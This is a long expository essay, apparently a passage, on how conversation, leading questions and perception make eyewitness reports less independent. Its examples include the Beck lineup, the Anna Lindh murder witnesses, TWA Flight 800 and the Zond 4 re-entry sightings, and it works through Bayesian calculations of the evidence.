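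The most likely explanation is that a moderate bias, from resemblance, poor fillers or both, gave each woman about a 45% chance of picking Beck. That is close to the 52% chance for a guilty man in a fair lineup, so no number of identifications could distinguish the two cases. The odds of guilt then depend almost entirely on how common such biased parades were. If one in a hundred was this biased, the odds would be about 70 to 1. If one in four was, they would be about 3.5 to 1, and that rate is easy to believe when police filled parades from the street. Both figures assume even odds of guilt before the parade, which is generous to the prosecution because Beck was arrested only for looking like the swindler.

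A record placing Beck in Peru in 1877, or a prison doctor's note, would have settled the matter. Neither depended on anyone's impression of his face, so whatever misled the women could not have affected them.

### Lineups with very large audiences

Two public demonstrations have shown a lineup to far more witnesses than any trial could call. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Buckhout had a New York television station broadcast a staged purse-snatching that lasted a few seconds, followed by a lineup. About 2,000 viewers phoned in their choice, and only about one in seven was right, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

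At a World Science Festival event, the organizers staged a theft on a well-lit stage in the middle of a panel discussion and showed the audience photographs of six suspects about an hour later. The news site City Limits reports that 83% picked the wrong man. The other 17% were right, which is again about the rate that guessing would produce, since one in six is 16.7%. But the most popular choice "by far" was one of the five innocent men, whereas random guesses would have spread evenly over the six photographs.

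Majority rule would therefore have convicted him, and a larger audience would have made his lead more secure. The demonstration was not a controlled experiment, and the organizers may have chosen a photograph they expected to attract votes. Still, it shows how much depends on which of the six the police suspect. In a real lineup, five of them would be fillers. If the popular man had been a filler, the police would have known that the witnesses who chose him were wrong, but if he had been the suspect, those same witnesses would have agreed with the police.

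### How jurors respond to numbers

Taylor's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The Number of Unanimous Witnesses who Identify a Suspect from a Lineup*, was prompted partly by Gunn's paper. It tested whether jurors are overly impressed by a large number of witnesses. Volunteers acting as mock jurors read about a crime, saw the lineup of eight, and read how many witnesses had picked the same person. They then rated how likely that person was to be guilty. Some of the lineups were obviously biased. In one, the culprit had a scar and only one person in the lineup did.

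The mock jurors were more careful than Beck's jurors. They gave lower ratings of guilt when the lineup was biased, and lower still if someone warned them about the bias. Hearing that two witnesses rather than one had picked the suspect raised their ratings only when the lineup was clearly fair. This is sensible, because if only the suspect has a scar, anyone can pick him out, and a second person who does so adds no evidence. Having more than two witnesses made no further significant difference, which is roughly how the probability of guilt behaves in Gunn's model.

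Taylor's volunteers had an advantage over the jurors at the Old Bailey, though, because they could see the lineup. The jurors saw only Beck in the dock and a succession of women pointing at him. The volunteers also read a number on a page instead of watching ten confident people testify.

They did make two mistakes that bear on the Beck case. Their ratings fell less after Taylor corrected the number of witnesses downwards than they rose after an equal correction upwards. Their ratings also rose when the witnesses came forward in separate groups on different days, although this added no information about the suspect. Beck's accusers came forward in a similar way, a few at a time over the weeks after his arrest, and some came because they had read about earlier accusers.

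## The murder of Anna Lindh: witnesses who talked to each other

Most of Adolf Beck's accusers had met the swindler separately, so talking to each other can explain only part of their agreement. The witnesses to the attack on Anna Lindh, Sweden's foreign minister, were in the same shop when it happened, then waited together for the police to interview them.

On Wednesday 10 September 2003, Lindh was shopping without a bodyguard at NK, a department store in central Stockholm. At about 4.20 pm a man stabbed her in a womenswear shop on the first floor and escaped. She died early the next morning. The Independent reported that a camera on the floor above had filmed the prime suspect about three minutes before the attack. No camera recorded the attack, so the first search depended on what witnesses said.

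### The camouflage jacket

Police put the witnesses together in a small room so that nobody would leave before giving a statement. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) reports that one witness told the others the attacker had worn a camouflage-patterned military jacket. Several of them then described the jacket to the police, who searched the surrounding area for a man wearing one and included that description in a national alert. Camera pictures showed the killer, Mijailo Mijailovic, in a grey hooded sweatshirt.

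The witnesses later admitted that they had discussed the attack while they were in the room together. Nobody had recorded their individual accounts beforehand, so the claim that the description of a camouflage jacket spread through conversation is an inference, though a good one. Several witnesses are unlikely to have independently mistaken a plain grey sweatshirt for camouflage, even after only a brief look, because the two don't look much alike.

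Conversation can't explain all of the witnesses' errors. The psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues compared the camera pictures with the descriptions that 29 witnesses gave the police, in one to five interviews each, in the month after the attack. They found that 42% of the reported attributes were incorrect, a higher error rate than in earlier studies of real cases. The witnesses were wrong about basic features such as height and age as well as about clothes, and people misjudge a stranger's height even when they haven't talked to other witnesses.

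After the media published pictures of the killer, witnesses' descriptions became fuller and more accurate, but only about his clothes. The most likely reason is that witnesses had seen the pictures, which show his sweatshirt much more clearly than his age. Even accurate information can make witnesses less independent, because a witness who first mentions the grey sweatshirt after seeing it in a newspaper is right but tells the police nothing they couldn't already see in the pictures.

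### Why people repeat what they hear

*When Eyewitnesses Talk*, by Wright, Memon and colleagues, describes three ways memory conformity can happen. A witness may not want to disagree with another witness, may trust the other's account more than their own, or may come to remember seeing something they only heard about.

An experiment by the psychologist Robert Baron and colleagues separates the first two. Volunteers tried to pick a culprit from a lineup after an actor posing as another volunteer had given a wrong answer. When the task was easy, people sometimes repeated an answer they knew was wrong, but less often if they believed that police and courts would use the results. When the task was hard, the same belief made them more likely to copy the actor, because they wanted to be right, doubted their own memory, and thought the actor seemed to know. Witnesses who caught only a glimpse of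 a serious crime are in much the same position, so knowing that their testimony matters may not stop them from copying each other.

People also decide whom to trust from cues that have little to do with accuracy. In one experiment that Gabbert and colleagues describe, both members of a pair looked at pictures for the same time, but the researchers told them one had looked for twice as long. The one who supposedly had less time was more likely to adopt the other's version. On a crowded Florida beach, researchers had a man ask someone in a group for the time, then showed two members of the group a lineup that didn't include him. Among those who answered second, bystanders were more than twice as likely to copy the first answer as people the man had spoken to.

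A confident witness can have a similar effect. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One was confident that McVeigh had come with another man. The other two did not mention a second man at first, but after the three talked, they remembered him too. The FBI searched at length for the suspected accomplice and now believes he was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

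A witness who agrees with others only to be polite can still give the police an honest account in private, unless their memory has also changed. In an experiment reported by Gabbert and colleagues, people wrongly included details from a partner's account in their own and, when asked where each detail had come from, attributed about half of them to the original pictures. In another experiment, people correctly identified the source of such details only 43% of the time. Witnesses usually discuss an event soon after it happens, often on the spot, so their memories of the event and the conversation share a time, place and subject and are hard to tell apart.

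### Two films of one crime

In the best-known experiment on memory conformity, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003, *Memory conformity*) showed the two members of each pair films of the same crime shot from different angles. Each film contained details that the other didn't, but the volunteers thought they had seen the same film. Some pairs discussed the crime before everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one of two details that they could only have got from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

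The 71% counts everyone who took over at least one of the two details, so the average chance that a given detail would spread was somewhere between 36% (if nobody took both) and 71% (if everybody who took one took both). The partners were accurately describing what they had seen, and a volunteer who believed that both of them had watched the same film had good reason to accept an extra detail. The experiment shows a loss of independence more than a loss of accuracy, because an investigator who interviewed the pair would record two sightings of something that only one of them saw.

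Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019), in *Eyewitness Memory Distortion Following Co-Witness Discussion*, ran a similar experiment with 486 people in ten countries, from Brazil to Japan, and found the same effect in all ten samples. People were more likely to adopt a partner's answer if they hadn't disputed it during the conversation. Arguing may not itself protect a memory, since people with a clear memory are probably both more willing to argue and harder to mislead.

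A much larger body of research covers misinformation from any source, including leading questions and written accounts. An earlier version of the meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 432 studies with 51,845 participants. On average, misinformation lowered scores on memory tests by 0.66 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received misinformation did worse than about three-quarters of those who received none. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.20 to 1.12. It may well be larger than average for witnesses who talk to each other. In an experiment that Gabbert and colleagues describe, people were more likely to repeat false details heard from a supposed fellow witness than false details read in a written account.

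### When a crowd hears its own estimates

Experiments on numerical estimates suggest that communication has a more complicated effect on a crowd than the harm described so far. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds they saw the group's average, all twelve estimates or, in the control condition, nothing about the others' answers.

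When students in groups of twelve saw each other's estimates, their estimates moved closer together, but the groups' combined estimates didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and sometimes outside it. The students nevertheless became more confident, so a group's agreement and confidence were not signs that its answer had improved.

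Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a different result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to evenly connected networks, to centralized networks in which a few people had far more influence than the rest, or to a control group without social information. The groups' estimates became more accurate in the evenly connected networks, but were as likely to get worse as to get better in the centralized ones.

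The layout of the network doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich groups were evenly connected too. Becker (2018), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, attributes the difference mainly to the small size of the Zurich experiment, which had only 24 sets of group answers per condition, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. Lorenz and colleagues found that the error fell slightly, particularly among students who saw the average. They attribute this to the unusual questions they used, which drew a few enormous guesses that pulled the average far above the truth. Most students had guessed too low, so moving towards the average moved them in the right direction.

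According to Becker, evenly connected groups improve because accurate people tend to change their answers less. Suppose, for example, that an alarm rang for 60 seconds and four witnesses estimate how long it lasted.

| What the witnesses do | Their estimates (seconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 30, 50, 90, 110 | 70 |
| All move most of the way to the average | 62, 66, 74, 78 | 70 |
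| The most accurate one doesn't move, and the others move halfway to the average | 50, 50, 80, 90 | 67.5 |
| All move halfway to the last witness, who is the most confident | 70, 80, 100, 110 | 90 |

The second row resembles the result that Lorenz and colleagues reported. The average stays at 70 and the range no longer includes the true answer. Yet each of the four witnesses is now closer to 60 than before. This follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

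**average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the estimates**

In the first row this is 1,100 = 100 + 1,000, and in the second it is 140 = 100 + 40. If the estimates move closer together and their average doesn't get worse, the individual estimates must become more accurate on average. In the last row the estimates also move closer together, but their average gets so much worse that individual error rises to 1,150.

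Such large losses are uncommon when people exchange estimates. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 group trials from six published experiments, including both of these. Estimates moved closer together in 90% of the trials, and individuals usually became more accurate even when their group's average got worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found in data from 2,885 people that the group's result depends on how the first estimates are distributed, as well as on the layout of the network.

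So a witness who wants to know what happened is often sensible to listen to others. An investigator, however, can collect all the separate accounts and combine them. After the witnesses have talked, each statement may be a little more accurate without the investigator learning any more from the whole set, which looks far more certain than it is.

Talking is also riskier for witnesses in a waiting room than for students in cubicles, partly because nobody controls who influences whom. Pilgrim and Becker note that discussion tends to give talkative or persuasive people extra weight, which brings a group closer to the last row of the table. Descriptions of clothes also can't be averaged. A witness who hears a higher numerical estimate can move partway towards it and keep some of their original judgment, but a witness who changes their description from a sweatshirt to a camouflage jacket keeps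 none of it.

### Interviewing witnesses together

Witnesses who talk can also correct each other. In *Recounting a Common Experience*, Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018) showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second film of a car chasing two people through the streets. Interviewers questioned each witness alone, then either alone or with their partner, and then alone again. Half of the pairs interviewed together received advice beforehand on how to help each other remember, but the advice made no detectable difference.

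In the second interview, pairs who spoke together made fewer errors than pairs whose members spoke separately. They left out 26% to 30% of the errors from their first interviews, compared with 18%. They also left out more of what they had got right, 21% compared with 11%. Since the interviewers had already recorded those correct details, the loss mattered little. These are the totals for an average pair over the first two interviews, counting each detail once:

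| Second interview | Correct details | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 57.6 | 14.7 | 80% |
| Together, without advice | 55.0 | 12.0 | 82% |
| Together, with advice | 53.9 | 11.4 | 82% |

The benefit is real but small. Errors from the first interview stay in these totals even if the pair later dropped them, so the totals understate the value of the corrections. But after the third interview, the difference in total errors was no longer statistically significant.

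These results don't contradict the experiments with two films, in which the researchers made sure that each partner had something to pass on that the other couldn't have seen. Vredeveldt and van Koppen's pairs had watched the same film, so one partner might remember better and object to the other's mistake. Lindh's witnesses had also seen a single event, and some of them could in principle have objected to the jacket. But they talked before giving statements, without an interviewer to ask each of them for details. Vredeveldt and van Koppen recommend joint interviews only after separate ones.

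### Counting a story once

Suppose ten people see an attacker and then wait in a room together. Eight tell the police he wore a camouflage jacket, but seven of them are repeating what the first person to speak said. The other two say he wore a grey sweatshirt. The ten statements contain at most three independent reports, one from the first speaker and two from the people who disagree.

Suppose a jacket and a sweatshirt are the only two possibilities, both are equally likely beforehand, and a witness who relies on their own memory has a 70% chance of being right. Each independent report then has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. If the police treat all ten statements as independent, the two for the sweatshirt cancel two of the eight for the jacket, and the remaining six give odds of about 160 to 1 in favour of the jacket. If they count the first speaker's story only once, there is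 one report of a jacket against two of a sweatshirt, and the odds are about 2.3 to 1 in favour of the sweatshirt.

Numerical reports have a similar problem. If eight of the ten witnesses give the first speaker's estimate of the attacker's height, averaging all ten gives that one person 80% of the weight. The variance of the average is then (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²)σ², or 0.66σ², where σ² is the variance of a single estimate, so the effective number of witnesses is only about 1.5. Counting the shared estimate once and averaging the three separate estimates would raise this to three.

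Three is the maximum number of independent sources because the two dissenters may have influenced each other, or they and the first speaker may have stood in the same bad light. The calculation assumes that the other seven would have repeated the first speaker's description whatever they had seen. If some would have objected to a description that clashed with their own memory, their agreement counts slightly in favour of the jacket. The finished statements don't show how much it counts, and even sorting the ten witnesses into three sources requires knowing who said what before the conversation began.

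### What investigators can do

The simplest precaution is to keep witnesses apart and ask them not to discuss what they saw, but this often comes too late. In an Australian survey of students who had seen a crime along with other people, 86% said they had talked about it with another witness.

Police can also record each person's account before it changes much. Gabbert and colleagues recommend a written questionnaire, the Self-Administered Interview, which witnesses fill in by themselves at the scene. In one test, people who used it reported 42% more correct details than people simply asked to write down what they remembered. In another, people who had filled it in recalled about 30% more correct details a week later than those who made no early record. In further research, people who had completed it were also better at resisting misinformation. In Stockholm, officers could have kept everyone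 in the building and still obtained separate accounts by handing out forms and asking for silence until everyone had finished.

Warning people afterwards works less well. In one experiment, 32% of witnesses repeated at least one false detail from a partner, and 28% still did so after a warning a week later. Another team had more success by telling people, in the same session as the conversation, to report only what they remembered seeing. This didn't eliminate the problem, because people can't leave out a partner's detail if they've forgotten where it came from.

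Interviewers should still ask all witnesses whom they have talked to, what they heard and which pictures they have seen. Their answers will be incomplete, so an early record helps to check them. Wright and colleagues advise against treating witnesses who have talked as independent evidence. After the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando in 1999, 16 witnesses viewed a lineup that included the suspect, Barry George, and only one identified him. She then shared a taxi with other witnesses, and they discussed the lineup. One of them, who hadn't felt able to pick anyone at the lineup, was "95% sure" after the ride that George was the man. A jury convicted George, and a second jury acquitted him in 2008. The police record of the responses at the lineup shows that the second witness became sure only after the taxi ride.

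## TWA Flight 800: what witnesses saw and what they inferred

The light that hundreds of people saw off Long Island in July 1996 was real, unlike the camouflage jacket in the Lindh case. People have argued ever since about what the light was.

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, left New York's Kennedy airport on the evening of 17 July with 230 people on board. About twelve minutes later it exploded and fell into the Atlantic some eight miles from the coast, killing everyone. According to CNN's *Witnessed* (2014), people suspected terrorism almost at once, and many witnesses described a streak of light heading towards the plane before it blew up. Mayer, who chaired the group that studied these accounts, called them "the first and only indication of a missile attack" in *Witnesses*, a set of slides for a meeting of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency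 that investigates air crashes.

### From interviews to numbers

FBI agents interviewed more than 300 people in the first three days and about 300 more in the following week. The Board learned who the witnesses were only after 21 months, and decided it was too late to question most of them again. Its figures therefore come from the agents' written summaries.

According to the NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000), nine trained readers filled in a worksheet for each witness. At least two readers judged every account separately, and a third broke ties for 361 of the 755 witnesses, which shows how vague many of the summaries were. Mayer's group then checked the accounts of a streak and overruled the readers on 92 witnesses.

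The group defined a streak as a moving light, such as a flare, firework or shooting star, that the witness saw before any fireball. A fireball could hang in the air or fall, but not rise.

| What the summary described | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Any sight or sound of the crash | 736 |
| A fireball | 599 |
| A fireball splitting in two | 200 |
| A streak of light | 258 |
| Both a streak and a fireball | 210 |
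| A streak going straight up, or nearly | 38 |
| A streak starting at the surface or the horizon | 25 |

The last two rows overlap, and together they cover 56 people. The group noted that witnesses usually described the streaks as rising, but it didn't count how many did.

### How the aircraft broke up

The Board set out its case in the *Aircraft Accident Report* (2000). The first pieces to fall came from in and around the centre wing tank, a fuel tank in the body of the aircraft between the wings. It held little fuel but a lot of warm, flammable vapour. A beam inside the tank had swung forward and left marks on the wall in front of it, so the pressure had come from within. In laboratory tests, burning vapour of this kind raised the pressure by 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, more than the 20 to 25 at which the beam would have failed.

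Salvage crews recovered about 95% of the fuselage. Investigators found none of the pitting or holes from high-speed fragments that a warhead leaves, and no missing area was big enough to have contained all the damage a warhead would have done. The FBI found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage, but those pieces had no blast damage. Tests showed that such traces disappear after two days in seawater, so the Board thought they might have come from the military crews and ships used in the salvage. The Board never established what ignited the vapour. Its best guess was a short circuit that sent too much voltage into the wiring of the fuel gauges.

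Computer simulations gave the following sequence, which the table combines with Mayer's list of what people could have seen from a distance.

| Seconds after the tank exploded | What happened | What a witness could see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The tank exploded inside the aircraft | Probably nothing |
| 3–5 | The nose broke off | Probably nothing |
| 5–34 | The burning remainder climbed, then turned downwards | A streak of light |
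| About 34 | The outer wings broke off | A fireball beginning |
| Soon afterwards | The left wing separated | The fireball splitting |
| 47–54 | The main wreckage hit the sea | The fireball disappearing |

The aircraft could climb after losing its nose because it was lighter and its tail-heavy remains pitched upwards. In the Board's simulations, it climbed from 13,800 feet to 15,000 or 16,000 feet. According to *Still Bearing Witness* in The Village Voice, the CIA had earlier made an animation for the FBI showing the burning aircraft climbing several thousand feet.

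The Board's smaller climb would have looked slight from the shore. To someone 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) away, the light would have risen from about 13 degrees above the horizon to 14 or 15. The main wreckage landed about 2.3 nautical miles east-north-east of the aircraft's last radar position, so someone watching from that distance due north would have seen the light move about 13 degrees sideways as it rose and then fell. That fits a flare drifting across the sky better than one going straight up.

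### Putting the accounts on a clock

If a witness saw a missile, the light must have come before the fuel tank exploded. Several accounts include details that can be used to check this, and sound is the most useful because it takes so long to arrive. The CIA calculated that the sound of the explosion took more than 40 seconds to reach each of 58 witnesses who had reported hearing something, so anything they saw as the sound first reached them happened well after the explosion.

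One witness, 8.5 nautical miles from the aircraft, saw a reddish-orange object "burst into a larger fire" and heard two explosions about 15 seconds later. At the speed of sound that the witness group used, 1,074 feet per second, the noise of the tank exploding would have taken 48 seconds to reach the witness. The burst of fire therefore came about 33 seconds after the tank exploded, almost exactly when the outer wings break off in the simulations. If the noise came from a later explosion, the burst came later still. The close match is partly luck, since the 15 seconds was an estimate, but an error of ten seconds either way would still put the burst well after the tank exploded.

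Thirty-eight seconds after Flight 800 lost power, air traffic control recorded the captain of another airliner, Eastwind Flight 507, reporting an explosion. The time of that report therefore doesn't depend on memory. The captain wrote that night that the call had been immediate, but in 1999 recalled waiting about ten seconds. On either account, the explosion the captain reported was the fireball, not the bursting tank.

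A passenger on USAir Flight 217 saw a small plane pass underneath, then a "flare" 15 to 20 seconds later, then an explosion. Radar showed that the small plane passed at about the moment Flight 800's tank exploded, so the "flare" appeared after the tank explosion. This account shows that the burning aircraft could look like a flare to someone who didn't know what it was.

### What a missile would have looked like

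Nobody had data on how visible a shoulder-launched missile would be from several miles away, so in April 2000 the Board arranged a test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Observers stood at intervals up to 14 nautical miles from the launch site. They heard nine countdowns without knowing that only three would end in a launch.

Everyone saw all three missiles as a bright light rising from the surface. Each light lasted seven or eight seconds, until the motor burned out. The missile then coasted unseen for seven or eight seconds before self-destructing. Even these forewarned observers reported something moving on four occasions when nobody had launched anything.

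A missile attack should therefore have produced two lights. The first would climb fast and steeply, then go out. After a gap of up to seven seconds, the burning aircraft would appear as a slower light and move mostly sideways for about 30 seconds before becoming a fireball. The Board found no account of this sequence. It also calculated that anyone who saw a missile would have seen it at least 41 seconds before the fireball began. Major Frederick Meyer, a National Guard helicopter pilot, put the interval between the streak and the fireball at one to five seconds.

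The observers at Eglin knew where and when to look, whereas people on a beach might easily have noticed one light and missed the other. The witness group thought that only 11 people might have had an extended view. The FBI summaries are also brief, and three mention two rising streaks. The lack of any complete description is still evidence against a missile, but weaker than if 736 people had watched from start to finish.

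### One light, two explanations

"A light moved upward" is an observation. "It came from the beach" is partly an inference, unless the witness was watching the beach when the light left it. "A missile struck the aircraft" adds a weapon, a target and a collision, and the witness may have seen none of them. Meyer made this distinction in an interview with the NTSB. The agency's *Response to Petition for Reconsideration* (2014) quotes Meyer denying having called the object a missile and insisting, "I said I saw a streak of light". Meyer later told reporters that a missile had brought down the aircraft.

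What witnesses saw and what they inferred need separate calculations. Suppose a missile attack would produce a visible moving light 96% of the time, and a tank explosion followed by burning flight would do so 80% of the time. Hundreds of reports leave no doubt that there was a light, but the likelihood ratio it gives in favour of a missile is only 96/80, or 1.2. If the odds of a missile were 1 to 20 beforehand, the light raises them to 1.2 to 20, a change in probability from 4.8% to 5.7%.

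Applying the 1.2 once for each of the 258 witnesses would be a serious mistake. It would turn odds of 1 to 20 in favour of a missile into more than 10¹⁹ to 1, using evidence that barely distinguishes the two explanations. The reports are separate evidence that a light was there, but not of what caused it. Similarly, the watchers on the quay could establish that something had floated past, but not whether it was a boat or a log.

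A police study shows how the same observations can support both inferences. In the two weeks after the crash, an officer from the Suffolk County marine bureau took witnesses back to where they had stood and measured the direction in which they had seen the light. The officer plotted eleven lines, found two points where they seemed to cross, and advised the FBI to search there for evidence of a missile. When the Board plotted the same lines, most of them ran through the area where the main wreckage had fallen. The witnesses had apparently pointed at the falling aircraft. (Three pairs of lines were identical, so the eleven amounted to no more than eight independent bearings.)

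### "How long did the missile fly?"

FBI agents were looking for evidence of a crime, and one of them told the witness group that the interview summaries tended to include details relevant to a missile and omit others. A list of suggested questions included "How long did the missile fly?" and "Were scorch marks visible?" Missile experts sat in on some interviews. Nobody kept a word-for-word record, and the witnesses had no chance to correct the summaries. Agents sometimes interviewed married couples together and wrote a single account for both.

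Questions like these can add details to a memory. The *Aircraft Accident Report* cites an experiment in which volunteers watched a film of a bank robbery and then answered questions about a robber who had no gun. Volunteers asked "What did the other guy's gun look like?" were much more likely to describe a gun if they believed the interviewer had seen the film. Those asked only whether he had a gun made the mistake less often. A witness questioned by an FBI agent and a missile expert had good reason to think that the interviewers knew what had happened.

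Some summaries seem to contain the agent's inference instead of the witness's observation. In one, a witness sees a red ball rise and then a large fireball "upon impact", but the agent's notes don't include the word "impact" or mention anything the ball could have hit. Another witness described the light as "going straight up, not zig zag". This may have been an answer to a question about whether the light changed course, in which case "straight up" didn't mean vertical.

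Leading questions can't explain why witnesses reported a streak at all, however. The agent said the FBI began to suspect a missile because so many people had already described seeing a flare or firework before the fireball. Leading questions better explain why a witness would call the light a missile, or say it rose from the ground after first noticing it above a rooftop.

News coverage had a similar effect. Almost nobody realized at the time that they were watching an air crash. After hearing the news, one man who had been 31 nautical miles away concluded that he had seen a missile. Other witnesses whose first summaries don't mention a missile later said they believed one had hit the aircraft. News reports can also become part of a witness's memory, as another witness's story can. The number of witnesses who believe in a missile therefore depends partly on how widely the theory was reported.

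### The accounts that don't fit

The Board acknowledged that the 56 accounts of a streak that rose vertically, or started at the surface or horizon, don't match the aircraft's calculated path, and it suggested several reasons. People tend to think a light over open water is only as far away as a nearer object, such as a house. A witness on a bridge at Westhampton Beach first described "cheap fireworks coming off the beach", but later said the light had already been in the sky above a house. At least two other witnesses made a similar correction. Fourteen of the 38 people who described a vertical path were in vehicles or boats or on a surfboard, and their movement could have made the light seem to move differently. The aircraft was flying almost directly towards people looking south-west, which could make it appear to rise.

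This last explanation can cover only some of the 38, because they were scattered all over Long Island. The other explanations are plausible, but the Board had no figure for how often such mistakes happen. If 20% of people who see a distant burning aircraft describe it as rising vertically or from the surface, 258 witnesses should produce about 52 such accounts, close to the 56 recorded. If only 5% do, they should produce about 13, and the rest would need another explanation. The test at Eglin showed what people report when they see a missile, but there was no comparable test for a burning airliner.

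Critics think the Board's coding hid the problem. *TWA Flight 800 Missile Theory* (Goddard, 2001) quotes an earlier Board study in which 94% of 102 witnesses, or about 96 people, said the streak had come from the surface. The later study counted only 33 people who had seen the streak begin, 25 of whom placed its start at the surface or horizon. Both proportions are high partly because people who look up and see a light already in the sky won't usually claim to have seen where it started, so those who do name a starting point will mostly name the ground or the sea. But the fall from about 96 people to 25 shows how much the count depended on the coders' definitions.

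Goddard also argues that the witness sketches in the official report show the light moving in the opposite direction to Flight 800. The larger set of witness summaries is more mixed. Of the 90 people whose summaries gave a compass direction for a streak that wasn't vertical, 45 said east, roughly the aircraft's direction, and 23 said west.

Seven witnesses said they saw an airliner and a separate streak at the same time. If even one of them was right, the streak was not the aircraft. But one of the seven, who was 15.7 nautical miles away, also described "fissures" opening in the fuselage. At that distance, the eye can't normally separate details less than about eight metres apart.

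The Village Voice's *Flight 800's Last Stage* also criticizes the CIA's analysis. A reporter who read about two-thirds of the FBI summaries found numerous accounts of a rising light and could not tell how the CIA had chosen the 244 interviews it used. The sound calculation is hard to dispute for the people it covers, but it doesn't show what the other witnesses saw.

### The petition to reopen the case

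In June 2013, a group that included former investigators, relatives of the victims and scientists asked the Board to reconsider its findings. They argued that radar had tracked debris flying about half a mile south, too fast to have come from a fuel-tank explosion. They also submitted 20 FBI interview summaries that the Board had not seen, claimed about 100 positive tests for explosives, and complained that the FBI had kept the Board's investigators away from the witnesses.

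The Board rejected the petition in July 2014, replying that the petitioners had confused how finely the radar measured direction with how accurately it did so, and had understated the error about tenfold. Radar positions half a mile apart therefore could not establish the path of a piece of debris. An FBI report listed explosives on only the three pieces already known to have them. Eight of the 20 new witness summaries mentioned a rising light, and three of those eight placed its start at the ground, sea or horizon. Adding the 20 summaries raised the share of witnesses who saw a streak from 35% to 35.2%. The new accounts could hardly change the Board's conclusion, because it had never doubted that people saw a light.

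The petitioners also disputed the climb, saying that the simulated path diverged from the radar data just where the climb began. The Board answered that one radar study did show the aircraft continuing upwards. But the altitudes in that study were uncertain by 3,000 feet either way, which is more than the whole climb. The case for the climb therefore rests on aerodynamic calculations using figures from Boeing. A smaller climb would make the rising streak harder to explain, but the case against a missile doesn't depend on the climb, because the wreckage lacks the holes that missile fragments would have made.

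The NTSB conceded that the petitioners were right about access to the witnesses and that the FBI's control had caused problems. In 2000, Congress clarified when the Board must give way to a criminal investigation. Under a 2005 agreement, the FBI must coordinate with the Board's lead investigator on its interviews unless the authorities have formally declared the crash a suspected crime.

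## Lights in the sky: the Zond 4 re-entry of 1968 and the New Jersey drone reports of 2024

At about 9:45 pm on 3 March 1968, hundreds of people between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw a procession of fiery objects with golden-orange tails cross the sky. NORAD, the North American air defence command, soon identified them as debris from the launch of Zond 4, an unmanned Soviet spacecraft, burning up in the atmosphere. The investigators of Flight 800, by contrast, had to work out what their witnesses had been looking at.

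The US Air Force gave its file of witness reports to the University of Colorado, whose study of UFOs became known as the Condon report. In a chapter of that study, *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, the astronomer William Hartmann compared the reports with what had been in the sky. The debris probably came from the rocket that had launched the spacecraft, though Hartmann believed it was the spacecraft itself. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Zond-4 mission*, the spacecraft was on its way into deep space at the time and self-destructed on 9 March after a control failure on its return.

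The file held 78 reports. About a quarter pointed clearly to a re-entry, another quarter were misleading, and the rest were too vague to settle anything. Hartmann counted what people said in the 30 or so detailed ones:

| What the witness reported | Reports | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| No sound | 20 | Yes |
| Objects flying in "formation" | 17 | Misleading |
| Less than 20 miles away | 13 | No |
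| Perhaps a meteor or a re-entry | 12 | Yes, or close |
| A straight, steady path | 12 | Yes |
| A rocket, cigar or saucer shape | 7 | No |
| A change of direction | 6 | No |
| Windows | 3 | No |

One witness described a fat cigar with squarish windows, lit from inside, and a fuselage that looked riveted together. Another reported that everyone present had seen a long, wingless vehicle like a jet airliner, with many windows. Both had seen a string of burning fragments many miles up.

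### How separate lights become one craft

The fragments followed nearly the same path at nearly the same speed, so the gaps between them hardly changed. People tend to see things that move together as parts of one thing, and they are usually right. For example, two lights that stay the same distance apart on a dark road are nearly always the headlights of a car, and a driver needs to react to them before seeing the rest of it.

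At night, though, a dark hull looks the same as empty sky, so witnesses see nothing to contradict the idea that a hull joins the lights. In Hartmann's account, a cautious witness reports three points of light that keep their spacing. Another says they are flying in formation, which suggests pilots. A third imagines a dark shape connecting them and takes the lights for windows. Hartmann called this the "airship effect". It can occur without contact between witnesses, because they share the same habits of vision and have similar ideas of what flies.

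Films about flying saucers probably influenced the descriptions in 1968, but they can't be the only cause. In February 1913, a string of meteors passed from Saskatchewan to the New Jersey coast, and the astronomer C. A. Chant published accounts from nearly 150 witnesses. Several had thought of an airship or a giant flying machine, and one described two tiers of lights along its sides. Flying saucers were not yet part of popular culture, so people interpreted the lights as the kinds of aircraft they had heard of.

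Hartmann also compared other people's reports with his own view of a re-entry. In September 1967 he watched from Tucson, Arizona, as satellite debris burned up, then asked for sightings through a local newspaper. Of the 15 people who telephoned, about a quarter gave accurate reports and a quarter gave seriously misleading ones. One described something "like a fat airplane" with a big window. Another chapter of the Condon report, *Case studies during the term of the project*, suggests that familiarity with aircraft doesn't prevent this mistake. Four crew members on a night flight from Lima to Mexico reported two bright lights, and one of them said the lights seemed to be connected by a body with a suggestion of windows.

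### The most detailed reports were the worst

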